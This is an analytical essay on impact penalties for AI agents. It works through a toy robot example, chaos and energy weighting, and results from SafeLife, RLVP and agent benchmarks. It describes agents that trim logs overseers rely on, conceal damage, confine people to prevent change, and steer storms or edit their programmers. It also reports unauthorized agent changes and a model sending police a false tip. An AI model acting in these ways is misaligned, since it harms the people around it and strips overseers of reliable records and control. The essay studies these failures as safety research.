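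The penalty is in effect a fixed deduction for acting. It deters the agent from tasks with a low reward but doesn't affect how the agent carries out the tasks it takes on. At λ = 0.02 the penalty is 20 points, so the robot won't fetch a cup for a reward of 10. If a job is worth 49 points done carefully and 50 done recklessly, the robot will take it on and do it recklessly.

This also makes λ dangerous to adjust by trial and error. A designer who starts at 0.02 sees an idle robot, which suggests that the penalty is too strong, so the designer lowers λ a little at a time. When λ falls below 0.01, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to breaking the vase, with no stage in between at which it works carefully.

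### When the counts differ slightly

In practice the robot could count only the traces it can detect or predict, and the totals might not be exactly equal. Suppose it counts 1,000 traces for the careful fetch and 1,003 for the quick one, and the extra three come from the broken vase. Inaction is still exempt and counts as 0.

The three extra traces outweigh the extra point of reward only if λ is above 1/3, but the careful fetch beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.009, so no λ meets both conditions. A λ high enough to protect the vase would give the careful fetch a score of about −324, so the robot would do nothing.

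To see what would have to change, let the careful fetch earn a reward of R and leave N traces, and let the quick fetch earn *r* more and leave *n* more. The robot fetches carefully only if λ*n* > *r* and λN < R. Some value of λ satisfies both conditions only if

*n*/N > *r*/R.

The penalty works only if the relative difference in traces is greater than the relative difference in reward. Here the difference in traces is 3/1,000 and the difference in reward is 1/9, so the penalty fails. The broken vase would have to add at least 112 traces, and even counting forty fragments would not be enough. A more thorough count makes the shortfall larger. If better sensors raised the total for the careful fetch to a million, the vase would have to add more than 111,000.

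The exemption for inaction causes this failure. An idle robot still stirs the air with its cooling fan and writes to its log. Suppose we count these traces too and find 997 for doing nothing. The careful fetch then leaves only three more traces than inaction, and the robot prefers it to inaction as long as 3λ is less than 9. It still prefers the careful fetch to the quick one when λ is above 1/3, so it chooses the careful fetch for any λ between 1/3 and 3. At λ = 1, the scores are −991 for the careful fetch, −993 for the quick one and −997 for doing nothing.

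A penalty can thus be almost saturated and still work, provided the designer counts inaction by the same rule as everything else. The robot also has to count precisely, because the options differ only slightly in their large totals. If it overestimates the traces of the careful fetch by three, an error of 0.3 percent, its score at λ = 1 drops to −994 and the robot breaks the vase.

Weighting the traces leads to the same problem. Suppose only broken vases have any weight, and a million vases will break worldwide in the coming year. Moving air links the robot's kitchen to all of them. Assuming the fetch doesn't change how many others break, the careful fetch has a million traces and the quick one has a million and one. If doing nothing also counts as leaving a million traces, any λ above 1 makes the robot choose the careful fetch. If doing nothing is exempt, no λ makes it do so, because the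 relative difference in traces is one in a million, far below 1/9.

### When the robot's model improves

An agent can only count the connections it knows about. Arbital warns that an impact penalty may therefore seem to work during training and fail later. A less capable system may have a simple model of the world, in which most of its actions affect only a few things. Minimizing the number of affected variables then produces plans with few side effects, as the designer intended. As the system becomes more capable, it may learn that all its actions affect everything in its light cone, so the penalty no longer distinguishes one action from another. Yudkowsky uses the term "treacherous context change" for this kind of failure, in which a system that was safe in training becomes unsafe in later use. He adds that the change may come only when the system is too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

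Suppose the robot's model of the kitchen at first contains only the cup, the vase, the battery and the log. Both ways of fetching the cup drain the battery and add to the log, so the careful fetch leaves two traces and the quick one leaves three. Doing nothing leaves none, as far as the robot knows. With λ = 2, the careful fetch scores 5, the quick fetch 4 and doing nothing 0. The robot fetches carefully in every test, and the designer has no reason to suspect a problem.

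Then the robot learns how air and heat behave, and its count rises to 1,000 for both ways of fetching the cup. If it applies the same rule to inaction, the count for doing nothing also rises to 1,000, and the robot breaks the vase. If inaction is exempt, both ways of fetching the cup score nearly −2,000, and the robot stops working. So the exemption is harmful while the counts for the two ways still differ slightly, but it leads to the safer failure once they are equal, at least until someone lowers λ.

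The warning applies to penalties that the agent calculates from its own model. A designer could fix the list of variables before training, so that new knowledge adds nothing to it. But the robot would still learn that air connects its arm to every item on the list, and every item would count as a trace. The designer could also fix the list of connections that count. That would keep the number of traces small, but the penalty would miss damage that reached the vase by an unlisted route, and it would no longer be process-based.

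Learning more physics is enough to cause the failure that Yudkowsky describes, even if the agent doesn't deceive anyone or want to escape the penalty.

### How quickly small disturbances grow

A penalty that added up the sizes of changes, instead of just counting them, might distinguish breaking a vase from the much smaller change of nudging a molecule of air, as long as small changes stayed small. In a chaotic system they don't, because the difference between two almost identical starting states grows exponentially.

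Givental computed the path of a ball moving without friction on a square table four metres wide, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in the middle. He then computed it again from the same starting point, with the obstacle's radius larger by 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. The two paths look identical until between the 29th and 30th bounces off the obstacle, which is after nine seconds if the ball moves at 20 metres a second. Each bounce off the curved surface multiplies the gap between the paths by a large factor.

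Colliding molecules behave in the same way, and Schwartz (2021), in *Equilibrium*, derives the factor. Treat the molecules as hard balls with a radius *r* of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres that travel a distance *l* of about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions. If a molecule's direction is off by a small angle Δθ, it arrives at its next collision displaced sideways by *l*Δθ. Because it strikes the other ball at a slightly different point, it leaves at an angle that is off by about *l*Δθ/*r*. The error has grown by a factor of *l*/*r*, or about 1,000. After N further collisions it is

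(*l*/*r*)ᴺ Δθ ≈ 1,000ᴺ Δθ.

Schwartz applies this to someone waving an arm ten kilometres away. Moving a one-kilogram arm by one metre very slightly changes its gravitational pull on a molecule, and Schwartz concludes that the molecule is moving in a completely different direction after eight collisions. He mistakenly multiplies by the time between collisions once instead of squaring it. With the square, the change in pull shifts the molecule by about 10⁻⁴¹ metres before its next collision, a billion times less than he thought, but it still takes only about eleven collisions for the molecule's direction to change completely.

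The French mathematician Émile Borel had used the same idea in 1913. Principe (2008), in *La réception française de la mécanique statistique*, quotes his estimate that moving one gram of matter by one centimetre in a star changes gravitational fields here by much more than one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Borel compared a molecule's possible paths to a thin beam of light that bounces between convex mirrors and spreads out at each reflection. He assumed a tenfold spread per collision and a thousand collisions in a millionth of a second, so a change of one part in 10¹⁰⁰ would reach full size after about a hundred collisions, or a ten-millionth of a second. Borel concluded that physicists can only describe a gas statistically, since a single model with an exact position for every molecule is a fiction.

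The physicist Michael Berry extended the idea in 1978 to the gravity of an electron at the edge of the visible universe. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats Berry's calculation and adds one for a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy. Moving the butterfly's wing, which has a mass of a hundredth of a gram, by one centimetre changes the direction of a molecule in the Earth's atmosphere by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Each collision multiplies that change by about 1,000, so after about 30 collisions the molecule could be going in any direction. For the electron, Palmer finds that about 50 are enough.

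These estimates are rough. For example, a pull that moved all the molecules equally would not change any collision, so only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules matters. Allowing for this adds about four collisions to the estimate for the waving arm and about ten to the estimate for the butterfly.

A more serious objection is that such small shifts may have no physical meaning. The butterfly moves the first molecule by about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ metres, and Givental argues that no length below about 10⁻³⁵ metres is physically meaningful. On that view, the butterfly example shows how fast errors grow in a mathematical model, but not that a distant butterfly influences real molecules. This objection does not apply to the robot, because its arm hits the molecules directly. A molecule that rebounds from an arm moving at one metre a second can leave two metres a second, or 0.4 percent, faster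 than it would from a still arm. Even if that difference grows only tenfold per collision, a cautious figure that Givental also uses, the molecule's path is completely different after about three collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second.

### From molecules to the weather

Moving air carries these differences to larger scales. Palmer writes that once something has disturbed the molecules of the atmosphere, a large-scale weather pattern, such as a tornado in Texas, becomes uncertain within only a couple of weeks.

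Acting gently gives the robot very little extra time before a disturbance becomes large, because the disturbance grows exponentially and the delay depends on the logarithm of its initial size. Givental illustrates this with an asteroid whose position error grows from 1,000 kilometres to the distance between the Earth and the Sun within ten years. At the same rate, an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres would reach that size in less than a hundred years. The second error starts out smaller by a factor of 10⁴¹ but takes only about nine times as long.

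The weather in turn affects things that people care about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on impact penalties, gives the example of someone lifting a finger. This changes the weather, which eventually delays the conception of a child by a few seconds. A genetically different person is born, and that person's life changes the future in many further ways. So over a long enough period, even a list limited to human lives would contain large differences between the robot's options.

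### Why measuring size does not prevent saturation

Exponential growth stops when the difference is as large as the system allows. Suppose the robot works in a sealed cubic kitchen five metres across, and the penalty measures how far each molecule of air ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Once the air has mixed thoroughly, each molecule's two positions are like two random points in the room, about 3.3 metres apart on average. That average is the same whether the robot lifted the cup gently or swept everything off the shelf. If errors grow a thousandfold per collision, a disturbance a thousand times stronger sends the molecules on different paths one collision sooner.

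Doing nothing has a distance of zero from itself, while every other option has the maximum. This is the same as exempting inaction, with the maximum distance in place of C, so the robot again either stays idle or does the quick fetch. Comparing each molecule with its own starting position also fails, because molecules that travel at 500 metres a second soon end up far from where they began whatever the robot does. Every option, including inaction, therefore gets almost the same total.

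Arbital also points out that if every act already changes the weather as much as possible, an agent might as well steer the weather towards something it wants. Yudkowsky's examples are causing a hurricane in a chosen area and destroying a target with lightning.

Suppose an agent has two plans for the same task. One earns 9 points. The other earns 10 because it also steers a storm onto a town that is in the way. Both plans stir the air, and a few weeks later both have changed the weather by the maximum amount M. The scores are 9 − λM and 10 − λM, so no λ makes the agent prefer the first plan. The weather penalty is the same for the deliberate storm as for the accidental effects of walking across a room. A penalty that also measured the town's buildings soon after the storm would include the damage, but it would still add nothing for the storm itself.

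The same chaos makes this kind of harm difficult to carry out. Palmer argues that nobody can calculate where a molecule will be going after a hundred collisions, because the result would depend on the electrons in the computer doing the calculation. No agent could therefore work out which twitch of its arm today would lead to a particular hurricane next year. A stronger push shortly before the event would be easier to plan, and so would steering some other chaotic system that is easier to predict over short periods. In those cases, the penalty adds no obstacle beyond the difficulty of the plan.

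An agent that expects to carry out several tasks could also have a reason to control the weather permanently. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI ordered to paint cars uses tiny machines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. The AI's later actions would then no longer disturb the weather, so they would incur a smaller penalty for departing from inaction. The weather part of the penalty would not discourage the AI from building the control system, because painting the cars had already pushed that part to its maximum.

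## What does an agent do if only nearby traces are counted?

A designer who wants to avoid saturation can count only traces that are close in space and time. For example, the penalty might cover only what happens within five metres of the robot and within ten minutes of its action. Effects on the far side of the galaxy or on next year's weather would then not count.

No limit on distance and time can include the broken vase and leave out the air. A vase takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. In that time a disturbance in the air travels more than 150 metres, so it reaches everything else in the kitchen before the vase hits the floor.

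The designer therefore needs a limit on detection too. Suppose a tracker follows only contacts between household objects and ignores air. The counts then match those in the robot's first, simple model of the kitchen: two for the careful fetch (the battery and the log), three for the quick fetch and none for doing nothing. Any λ between 1 and 4.5 protects the vase. Like a fixed list of connections, the tracker means the penalty is not purely process-based, but someone could plausibly build this version.

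Every limit also leaves some damage unpenalized. Suppose the robot has to get rid of old paint. Under a five-metre limit, packing the tin for collection counts as changing a bag, a label and a cupboard, while pouring the paint down the drain counts as changing only the tin. A time limit has the same effect on delayed damage. If the robot overloads a shelf that collapses the next day, a ten-minute limit excludes the collapse.

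A similar limit, discussed on Arbital, would count only foreseeable effects. Yudkowsky worries that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it. He asks whether an agent could then release poisons into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

### Tracking objects and contacts

A tracker could start with the object the robot touches, check what that object touches next, and add anything the contact changes. It would repeat this until it reached the limit.

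*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, partly inspired by Salmon and Dowe, that draws graphs of this kind from images. The nodes are objects and the forces between them. When two balls collide, one learned controller selects the interacting pair, and another determines whether the force changes one ball or both. Balls that are not interacting have no link. The graph grows outwards from the object the agent acted on, and a threshold removes links whose estimated effect is very weak.

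The system uses these graphs to predict what will happen next, but nobody appears to have used the graphs in an impact penalty. The researchers tested it in one simulated world, where coloured objects can push only objects lighter than themselves. Its predictions ten steps ahead were generally better than those of the systems they compared it with.

The graphs themselves were less accurate. In tests with three objects, the system found about 40 percent of the real pushes, and it also drew links when no object was pushing another. About 74 percent of its links ran in the right direction, from the heavier object to the lighter one. These figures are averages over only two training runs.

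Missed links would weaken a penalty more than these percentages suggest, because one missed contact cuts off everything after it. If a tracker catches 40 percent of contacts and its misses are independent, it follows a whole chain of three contacts only about 6 percent of the time. The designer could multiply λ by 2.5 to make up for missed single contacts, but a chain of three would need a factor of about 16.

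The tracker's misses are also unlikely to stay random, because training favors whatever scores well, including actions whose effects the tracker happens to miss. Orujlu and colleagues' training procedure penalizes the system for each link it draws, to keep the graphs sparse. That is sensible for prediction, but it would encourage undercounting if the graphs were used to calculate an impact penalty.

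### Logs, messages and heat

The traces nearest to the robot are in its own memory and around its own motors. A penalty that counts only nearby traces therefore still counts the robot's log, though it leaves out the distant storm.

Suppose the robot writes one log entry for every movement and every check, making 40 entries for the careful fetch and 15 for the quick one. If we leave out the battery and count the broken vase as one trace, the careful fetch scores 9 − 40λ and the quick fetch scores 10 − 16λ, so the quick fetch, which breaks the vase, scores higher at every value of λ. If we instead count each of the vase's forty fragments as a trace, the quick fetch scores 10 − 55λ, and the robot fetches carefully if λ is between about 0.07 and 0.22.

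Even then, the robot can raise its score by λ points for each entry it leaves out, whatever the entry contains. The people overseeing the robot need those entries to find out what it did and why. Moving the recorder outside the robot's control doesn't solve the problem if its entries still count, because the robot still gains by acting in ways that leave less to record.

The obvious repair is to exempt the log. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of language-model agents on 201 office tasks, contains a narrow exemption of this sort. The test compares the changes an agent makes with those the user authorized. It also allows an agent to mark an email as read, but only if the agent does something else with the same email, such as replying to it or archiving it. The exemption does not cover calendars or support tickets.

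An exemption for logs would remove the reward for recording less, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to keep a complete record. The designer would have to require that separately.

Messages are harder to exempt, because they can do damage. If the robot cracks a plate and tells its owner, the owner remembers it, perhaps writes it down, and buys a new plate. These are all traces of the report, and the robot would leave fewer by keeping quiet. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that we don't want his car-painting AI to obscure people's vision so that they can't see that their cars are pink.

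Penalizing heat gives the agent a reason to compute less. A robot that spends ten seconds planning a route around the vase warms its surroundings more than one that sets off at once. Spending ten seconds searching for a reckless shortcut produces just as much heat, so the penalty discourages both kinds of planning equally.

### Holding the world still

Now suppose a robot works in a garden during a dry summer, and the grass catches fire. There are several ways in which the robot could be connected to the fire:

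- It drops a lit match.
- It lights the barbecue for its owner, who tips it over an hour later.
- It hands its owner a box of matches, and the owner starts a bonfire that gets out of control.
- It mends the garden gate, and a neighbour who pushes the gate open later drops a cigarette.

An unbroken chain of contacts leads from the robot to the burnt grass in every case. Most people would blame the robot for dropping the match and hardly anyone would blame it for mending the gate, but the penalty for the fire is the same. The robot therefore has a reason to withhold matches and keep neighbours out of the garden. AI safety researchers call this clinginess. An agent that is penalised for everything downstream of its actions tries to prevent change, including change caused by other people.

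The dusting robot can become clingy too. It scored 5 − λ for dusting everything and 4 for dusting everything except the vase that the cat was going to break. Suppose it can also dust everything and shut the cat in another room, which takes time and lowers its score by half a point. That option scores 4.5, so the robot shuts the cat away if λ is above 0.5.

When a tracker follows contacts, people add especially many traces, because they touch so many things. Suppose the robot delivers the cup, and over the next hour its owner touches 60 objects around the house. Unless the designer exempts them, all 60 count as traces of the delivery. If the robot locks the owner in the kitchen, locking the door adds two traces, but the owner touches only 20 objects. At λ = 0.1, ignoring the log and battery, the robot scores 3 points if it leaves the door open and 6.8 if it locks it.

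A one-minute limit would remove most of this incentive, since the owner can't touch much in a minute. But it would also leave out most delayed damage, including the collapsed shelf. A longer limit would count more harm and also give the robot more reason to control what people do.

The designer could instead end every chain at a human decision. The robot would lose no points for the bonfire or the neighbour's cigarette. It would also lose none for talking its owner into doing something destructive, so it could avoid penalties by getting people to do its riskier work. To prevent that, the designer would have to distinguish free choices from those made under pressure or after deception, and a record of physical contacts is not enough to tell them apart.

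Arbital describes more extreme versions under the name "stasis incentives". In one, an AI edits its programmers so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed inactive. In another, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state expected if it had done nothing.

Yudkowsky's examples concern a counterfactual penalty. Under a process-based penalty, spreading across galaxies would leave an enormous number of traces. With a distance limit, those traces wouldn't count, but neither would the changes that the AI was trying to prevent, so it would gain nothing by spreading. The programmers are a more realistic worry, because they work close to the system and react to what it does.

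### What agents did as the penalty rose

Experiments with other penalties have produced behaviour like this. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* includes a small grid world with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. An agent without a penalty reached its goal without trouble. Agents penalized for departing from the starting state stepped into the dish's path and knocked it off the belt, to stop the belt from carrying it to its usual destination.

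*SafeLife 1.0* tested a penalty of this kind on a larger scale. The agent walks around a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, adding or removing living cells next to it. An empty cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are. The agent earns one point for each unwanted red cell it removes, or three for each cell it creates in a marked area. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile and often lie in its way. Some boards also contain "spawners", which keep producing new yellow patterns at random.

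The penalty subtracted λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state and gave them back if the cell returned to that state. It excluded the agent's own cell and the cells that belonged to the agent's task. The researchers measured damage separately, by comparing the results with boards on which no agent had acted. They tested the agents on 100 fixed levels of each type and played each level ten times.

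The table shows the averages for removing red cells, where 1 stands for the maximum possible score or damage.

| λ | Task score, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task score, spawners | Green damage, spawners | Yellow damage, spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
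| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Without spawners, the penalty at λ = 1 reduced green damage by about 30 percent and lowered the task score only slightly.

With spawners, even λ = 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09, about what random variation alone would produce, to 0.91. Every new yellow cell was a departure from the starting state, so the agent gained points by destroying it. The average episode also grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000, as one would expect if the agent stayed to keep clearing cells. In a region that was empty except for spawners, agents with this penalty preferred to destroy the spawners.

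As λ rose, the agent went from working carelessly to suppressing the spawners' output. At λ = 1.5, it did almost nothing, and yellow damage returned to the level of random variation.

A separate task required the agent only to walk to an exit. Agents without a penalty reached it 64 percent of the time. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, they reached it 6.7 percent of the time and did no less damage to green patterns. The agents had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, which may partly explain this result.

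The SafeLife penalty compared states rather than tracing processes, so the experiment is only an analogy. A process-based penalty would not count a yellow cell until the agent's actions had affected it, so the agent would have no reason to attack spawners it had never touched. But once the agent had walked through a yellow region, the patterns that grew there afterwards would be its traces, and the agent would have a reason to stop them from growing.

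SafeLife would be a good place to test this. Under its Game of Life rules, influence spreads by at most one cell per step. The benchmark boards are 26 cells wide and their edges wrap around, so a strict count of every cell the agent might have influenced could cover a whole board after 13 steps. But new cells inherit the colour of most of their parents, so researchers can use colour to follow the descendants of cells the agent created. A penalty could count the cells that share the colour of those the agent created, much as Salmon used marks to trace causal processes. No one appears to have run this experiment.

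### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents show what happens when designers penalize particular actions, though these tests don't use a process-based penalty either. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with a fixed penalty for each action, such as running a destructive command, that broke a listed rule. When they trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because agents could avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

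Adding a reward for the task gave much better results. In tests where a small model typed real commands into a computer, the average number of violations per episode fell from 3.71 to 0.66. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four, so it had not become passive. Task success was only around 10 percent both with and without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

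Li and Shi penalized actions they already knew to be bad, whereas a general impact penalty is meant to catch damage nobody has listed. Their method also rewards the agent for taking required steps, such as checking a precondition before it acts. The same approach could work for logs, which a designer could reward instead of just exempting from the penalty.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* measured how often agents make changes that nobody asked for. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2 percent of runs contained at least one unauthorized change. In one task, where the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, four of the models sent the reply and also commented on a related internal ticket. The benchmark counts the comment as a violation because it measures permission rather than harm, though a colleague might well have found the comment useful.

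Its results also suggest that a penalty on messages would be a mistake. Some requests were ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the user's description, and the right response was to ask what the user meant. The agents made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of these runs, despite instructions to ask. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers told the agents to ask before sending anything outside the organization or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52 to 71 percent, but task completion also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. A question and the user's answer can easily leave more traces than a silent guess, so a penalty that simply counts traces would favor guessing.

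*ClashBench* (2026) put agents in conflict over resources that something else was already using. In its standard condition, the agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7 percent of all runs and in 77.7 percent of those in which they deliberately interfered. Detecting an effect on others was therefore not enough to make the agents avoid it. Some described the disruption as temporary or recoverable, even though it interrupted something the existing user depended on. A penalty that counted only lasting changes would give such disruptions equally little weight.

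### Where more trace means more harm

The insurance-style defence of the process-based penalty assumed that I(a) = c + kH(a), with the same c for every action. But logs, messages and heat make c vary between actions, because careful work often involves more checking, recording and asking.

Let the quick fetch earn *r* more reward than the careful one and do ΔH more harm, and let the careful fetch leave Δc more harmless traces. The robot prefers the careful fetch only if

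λ(kΔH − Δc) > *r*.

If Δc is larger than kΔH, the left side is negative and no λ works. In the log example, Δc was 25. The broken vase added either 1 trace or 40, depending on how the designer counted fragments, and the penalty worked only if the count was 40.

The defence is most convincing for breakage and mess. A robot that knocks over a bookcase moves more objects than one that knocks over a cup, and usually does more damage. If the tracker counts only displaced or broken household objects and ignores records, the number of harmless traces it counts varies much less between careful and careless work. Clinginess remains a problem, but the penalty is roughly proportional to the damage.

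Counting only nearby traces fails where the harm depends on content. An email to the wrong customer changes about as many things as an email to the right one. Quantity can be misleading even for physical waste. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If the penalty weight λ is high, the system shuts the plant down, and if λ is low, it may release toxic waste. That penalty uses an idle plant as its baseline, but tracing every kilogram of waste back to the reactor would rank the two reactions the same way.

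A count of traces may be more useful if the agent's score doesn't depend on it. Arbital suggests using an impact measure to sort a plan's effects by size, so operators can review the largest ones. *Challenges* proposes treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. Such a list would place a falling bookcase near the top but could still place an email to the wrong customer near the bottom.

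## Can traces be weighed by the energy they carry?

A plain count of traces gives a stirred air molecule the same weight as a shattered vase. A designer could choose other weights by hand, but it seems they could also come from physics. In Dowe's theory, a causal interaction is an exchange of a conserved quantity, such as energy, and every exchange has a size. The penalty could therefore weight each trace in proportion to the energy the agent passed to it. Dowe counts every contribution as a cause, however small. Under this repair, a negligible contribution would still count but would add almost nothing to the penalty.

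Nobody appears to have built such a penalty, so the only way to judge it is to do the arithmetic.

### Causation as a flow of energy

The idea is older than Dowe's theory. In *Causation and the flow of energy*, Fair (1979) argued that causation is a transfer of energy or momentum, and that physics had discovered this. His account was an alternative to the traditional analyses, which relied on laws of nature or on what would have happened without the cause.

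The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to identify causation by tracking energy or momentum. We first redescribe the cause and the effect as physical objects, such as a moving ball and a pane of glass. We then draw a surface between them and measure how fast energy or momentum flows across it. The first object's behaviour causes the second's if at least some of the second object's energy or momentum came from the first.

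Fair thought that this approach easily handled the standard counterexamples to its rivals. For example, when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle, Suzy's rock passes energy to the glass and Billy's passes none, so her throw is the cause, even if Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it.

Fair offered a programme rather than a finished theory. He left it to a future unified science to explain in detail how a transfer of energy makes it true that John's anger caused him to hit Bill. A penalty designer can't wait for that science, because an AI agent often affects people through what they read and believe.

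Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that Dowe's theory is Fair's theory with extra vocabulary. On Dowe's account, objects possess conserved quantities and interact by exchanging them. The terms "process" and "world-line" add only the uncontroversial claim that objects move. If Froeyman is right, weighing traces by the quantity exchanged uses the substantive part of Dowe's theory.

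Unlike Dowe's exchanges, though, Fair's transfers have a direction. An ice cube cools a drink by taking energy from it, so Fair's definition has trouble treating the ice as the cause of the cooling. The penalty should therefore count the size of an exchange, whichever way the energy flows. Otherwise a robot could chill an aquarium without penalty.

### What the weights would fix

Let e(a, s) be the energy that passes between action *a* and trace *s*. The penalty becomes

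I(a) = the sum of e(a, s) over all traces s in T(a) at some chosen moment after the action.

Unlike the older weight w(s), the new one can differ between an elbow and a duster that lead to the same broken vase.

Weighing traces by energy also deals with disturbances to the air. Suppose the robot's arm passes a tenth of a joule to the air as it fetches the cup. A kitchen five metres on each side holds about 3 × 10²⁷ air molecules, so each gets about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ joules on average. The disturbance may later reach a million vases around the world, but the total energy stays at a tenth of a joule however many things share it.

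Weighing traces by energy solves even the problem of weather. The robot's movements may help determine where a storm forms next month, but the storm's energy comes from the sun, so the penalty counts only the energy the robot gave the air. The drawback is that the penalty also leaves out the storm's energy when an agent steers a storm onto a town.

Conservation of energy keeps the total finite, but it also makes the total uninformative. The shares in all the traces at any one moment add up to the energy that the robot has released, and a meter on its battery would give practically the same number. Suppose the robot draws 100 watts, so that a careful fetch lasting 40 seconds releases 4 kilojoules and a quick one lasting 20 seconds releases 2. If λ is the penalty per kilojoule, the careful fetch scores 9 − 4λ and the quick fetch 10 − 2λ, so the quick fetch scores higher at every λ.

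A designer could exempt the robot's own heat and count only the energy its arm passes to other objects. That version would favor slow, gentle movement, which is often what we want near a vase. It is the most promising form of the repair, and it might be good enough for a robot that only moves heavy objects.

Another option is to penalize the robot for all the energy transferred along the chain, whatever its source. The penalty would then count the vase's fall, which gravity powers. But if the owner finishes the drink and drives to work, it would also count the energy from the petrol. A 50-litre tank holds about 1.6 billion joules, while a one-kilogram vase falling one metre releases about 10. The chain eventually reaches the weather, and the penalty saturates again.

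### Small energies and large consequences

Counting only the energy the agent supplies avoids that problem, but the resulting weights have little to do with how important the traces are. The table gives rough figures.

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| A 700-watt AI processor runs for an hour | 2,500,000 |
| A one-kilogram vase falls one metre | 10 |
| A robot dusts the vase | 0.5 |
| A push tips the vase over | 0.08 |
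| A finger presses a key | 0.002 |
| A computer erases one bit, at the theoretical minimum | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

The first figure is the energy that Nvidia's H100, a chip many companies have used to run AI models, uses in an hour (3,600 seconds) at its maximum power of 700 watts. The key press figure is based on a force of half a newton over four millimetres. The last figure comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

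Measured by energy, an hour of computing therefore weighs as much as 1.3 billion key presses, and a key press weighs as much as erasing several hundred quadrillion bits. Yet one key press can delete a photograph or send a payment to the wrong account, while an hour of computing may have no effect beyond heating the room.

The vase shows the same mismatch. If it is 30 centimetres tall and 10 wide at the base, tipping it over requires 0.08 joules to raise its centre of mass by about eight millimetres. Dusting it with a force of perhaps one newton over half a metre takes half a joule. Even if half of that stays in the cloth as heat, the vase receives about three times as much energy from the dusting as from the push that destroys it. The new weights therefore distinguish the two actions, but wrongly give more weight to dusting the vase than to knocking it over.

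Messages are a more serious problem, because their effects depend on who reads them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

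The tip is about 200 characters long. Pressing the keys to type it takes about 0.4 joules, roughly enough to lift a cup of tea ten centimetres. Erasing its 1,600 bits of data would take at least about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, the Landauer minimum, though real computers use far more.

The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the site never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

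If the tip had got past the spam filter, a detective might have spent days on a false lead, but the model would have supplied no more energy. A true tip of the same length that solved the murder would also have received the same weight. One more second of checking on a 700-watt processor would have used 700 joules, so a penalty that included computing would have been over a thousand times larger for the check than for the typing.

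### Would momentum work better?

Energy is one of the conserved quantities on Dowe's list, and the choice of quantity can greatly change the result. In Dowe's billiards example, a hundredth of a joule of light from the camera flash barely changes the black ball's momentum, which fits the common-sense view that the flash is negligible. But a billiard ball rolling at one metre a second has less than a tenth of a joule of kinetic energy, so when weighed by energy, the flash contributes about 12 percent as much as the collision.

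Momentum gives odd results elsewhere. One of the standard examples in this debate, discussed at length in Hausman's *Physical causation* (2002), is a tennis ball hit against a wall that stays standing. A 58-gram ball that arrives at 20 metres per second and bounces straight back transfers about 2.3 kilogram-metres per second of momentum to the wall, and nothing happens, whereas toppling the vase takes at most about 0.4.

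A designer who added several conserved quantities together, to offset the errors of each, would have to choose by hand how to weight them. Energy, momentum and charge come in different units, and physics provides no rates for converting them into a single score. Conserved quantities were attractive because they seemed to make such choices unnecessary.

### Harm that no energy reaches

In the examples so far, the agent has passed something to whatever it damaged, but in many accidents it would pass nothing. Suppose a 200-kilogram press hangs from a cable in a workshop, with a safety catch half a metre below it in case the cable breaks. A robot tidying up removes the catch. An hour later the cable breaks, and the press falls a metre onto the owner's hand.

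The fall releases about 2,000 joules, all from gravity. The robot spent perhaps a tenth of a joule lifting the catch, which is now in a drawer. The injury happened because the catch was missing, so no process runs from the robot to the injury, apart from a little stirred air.

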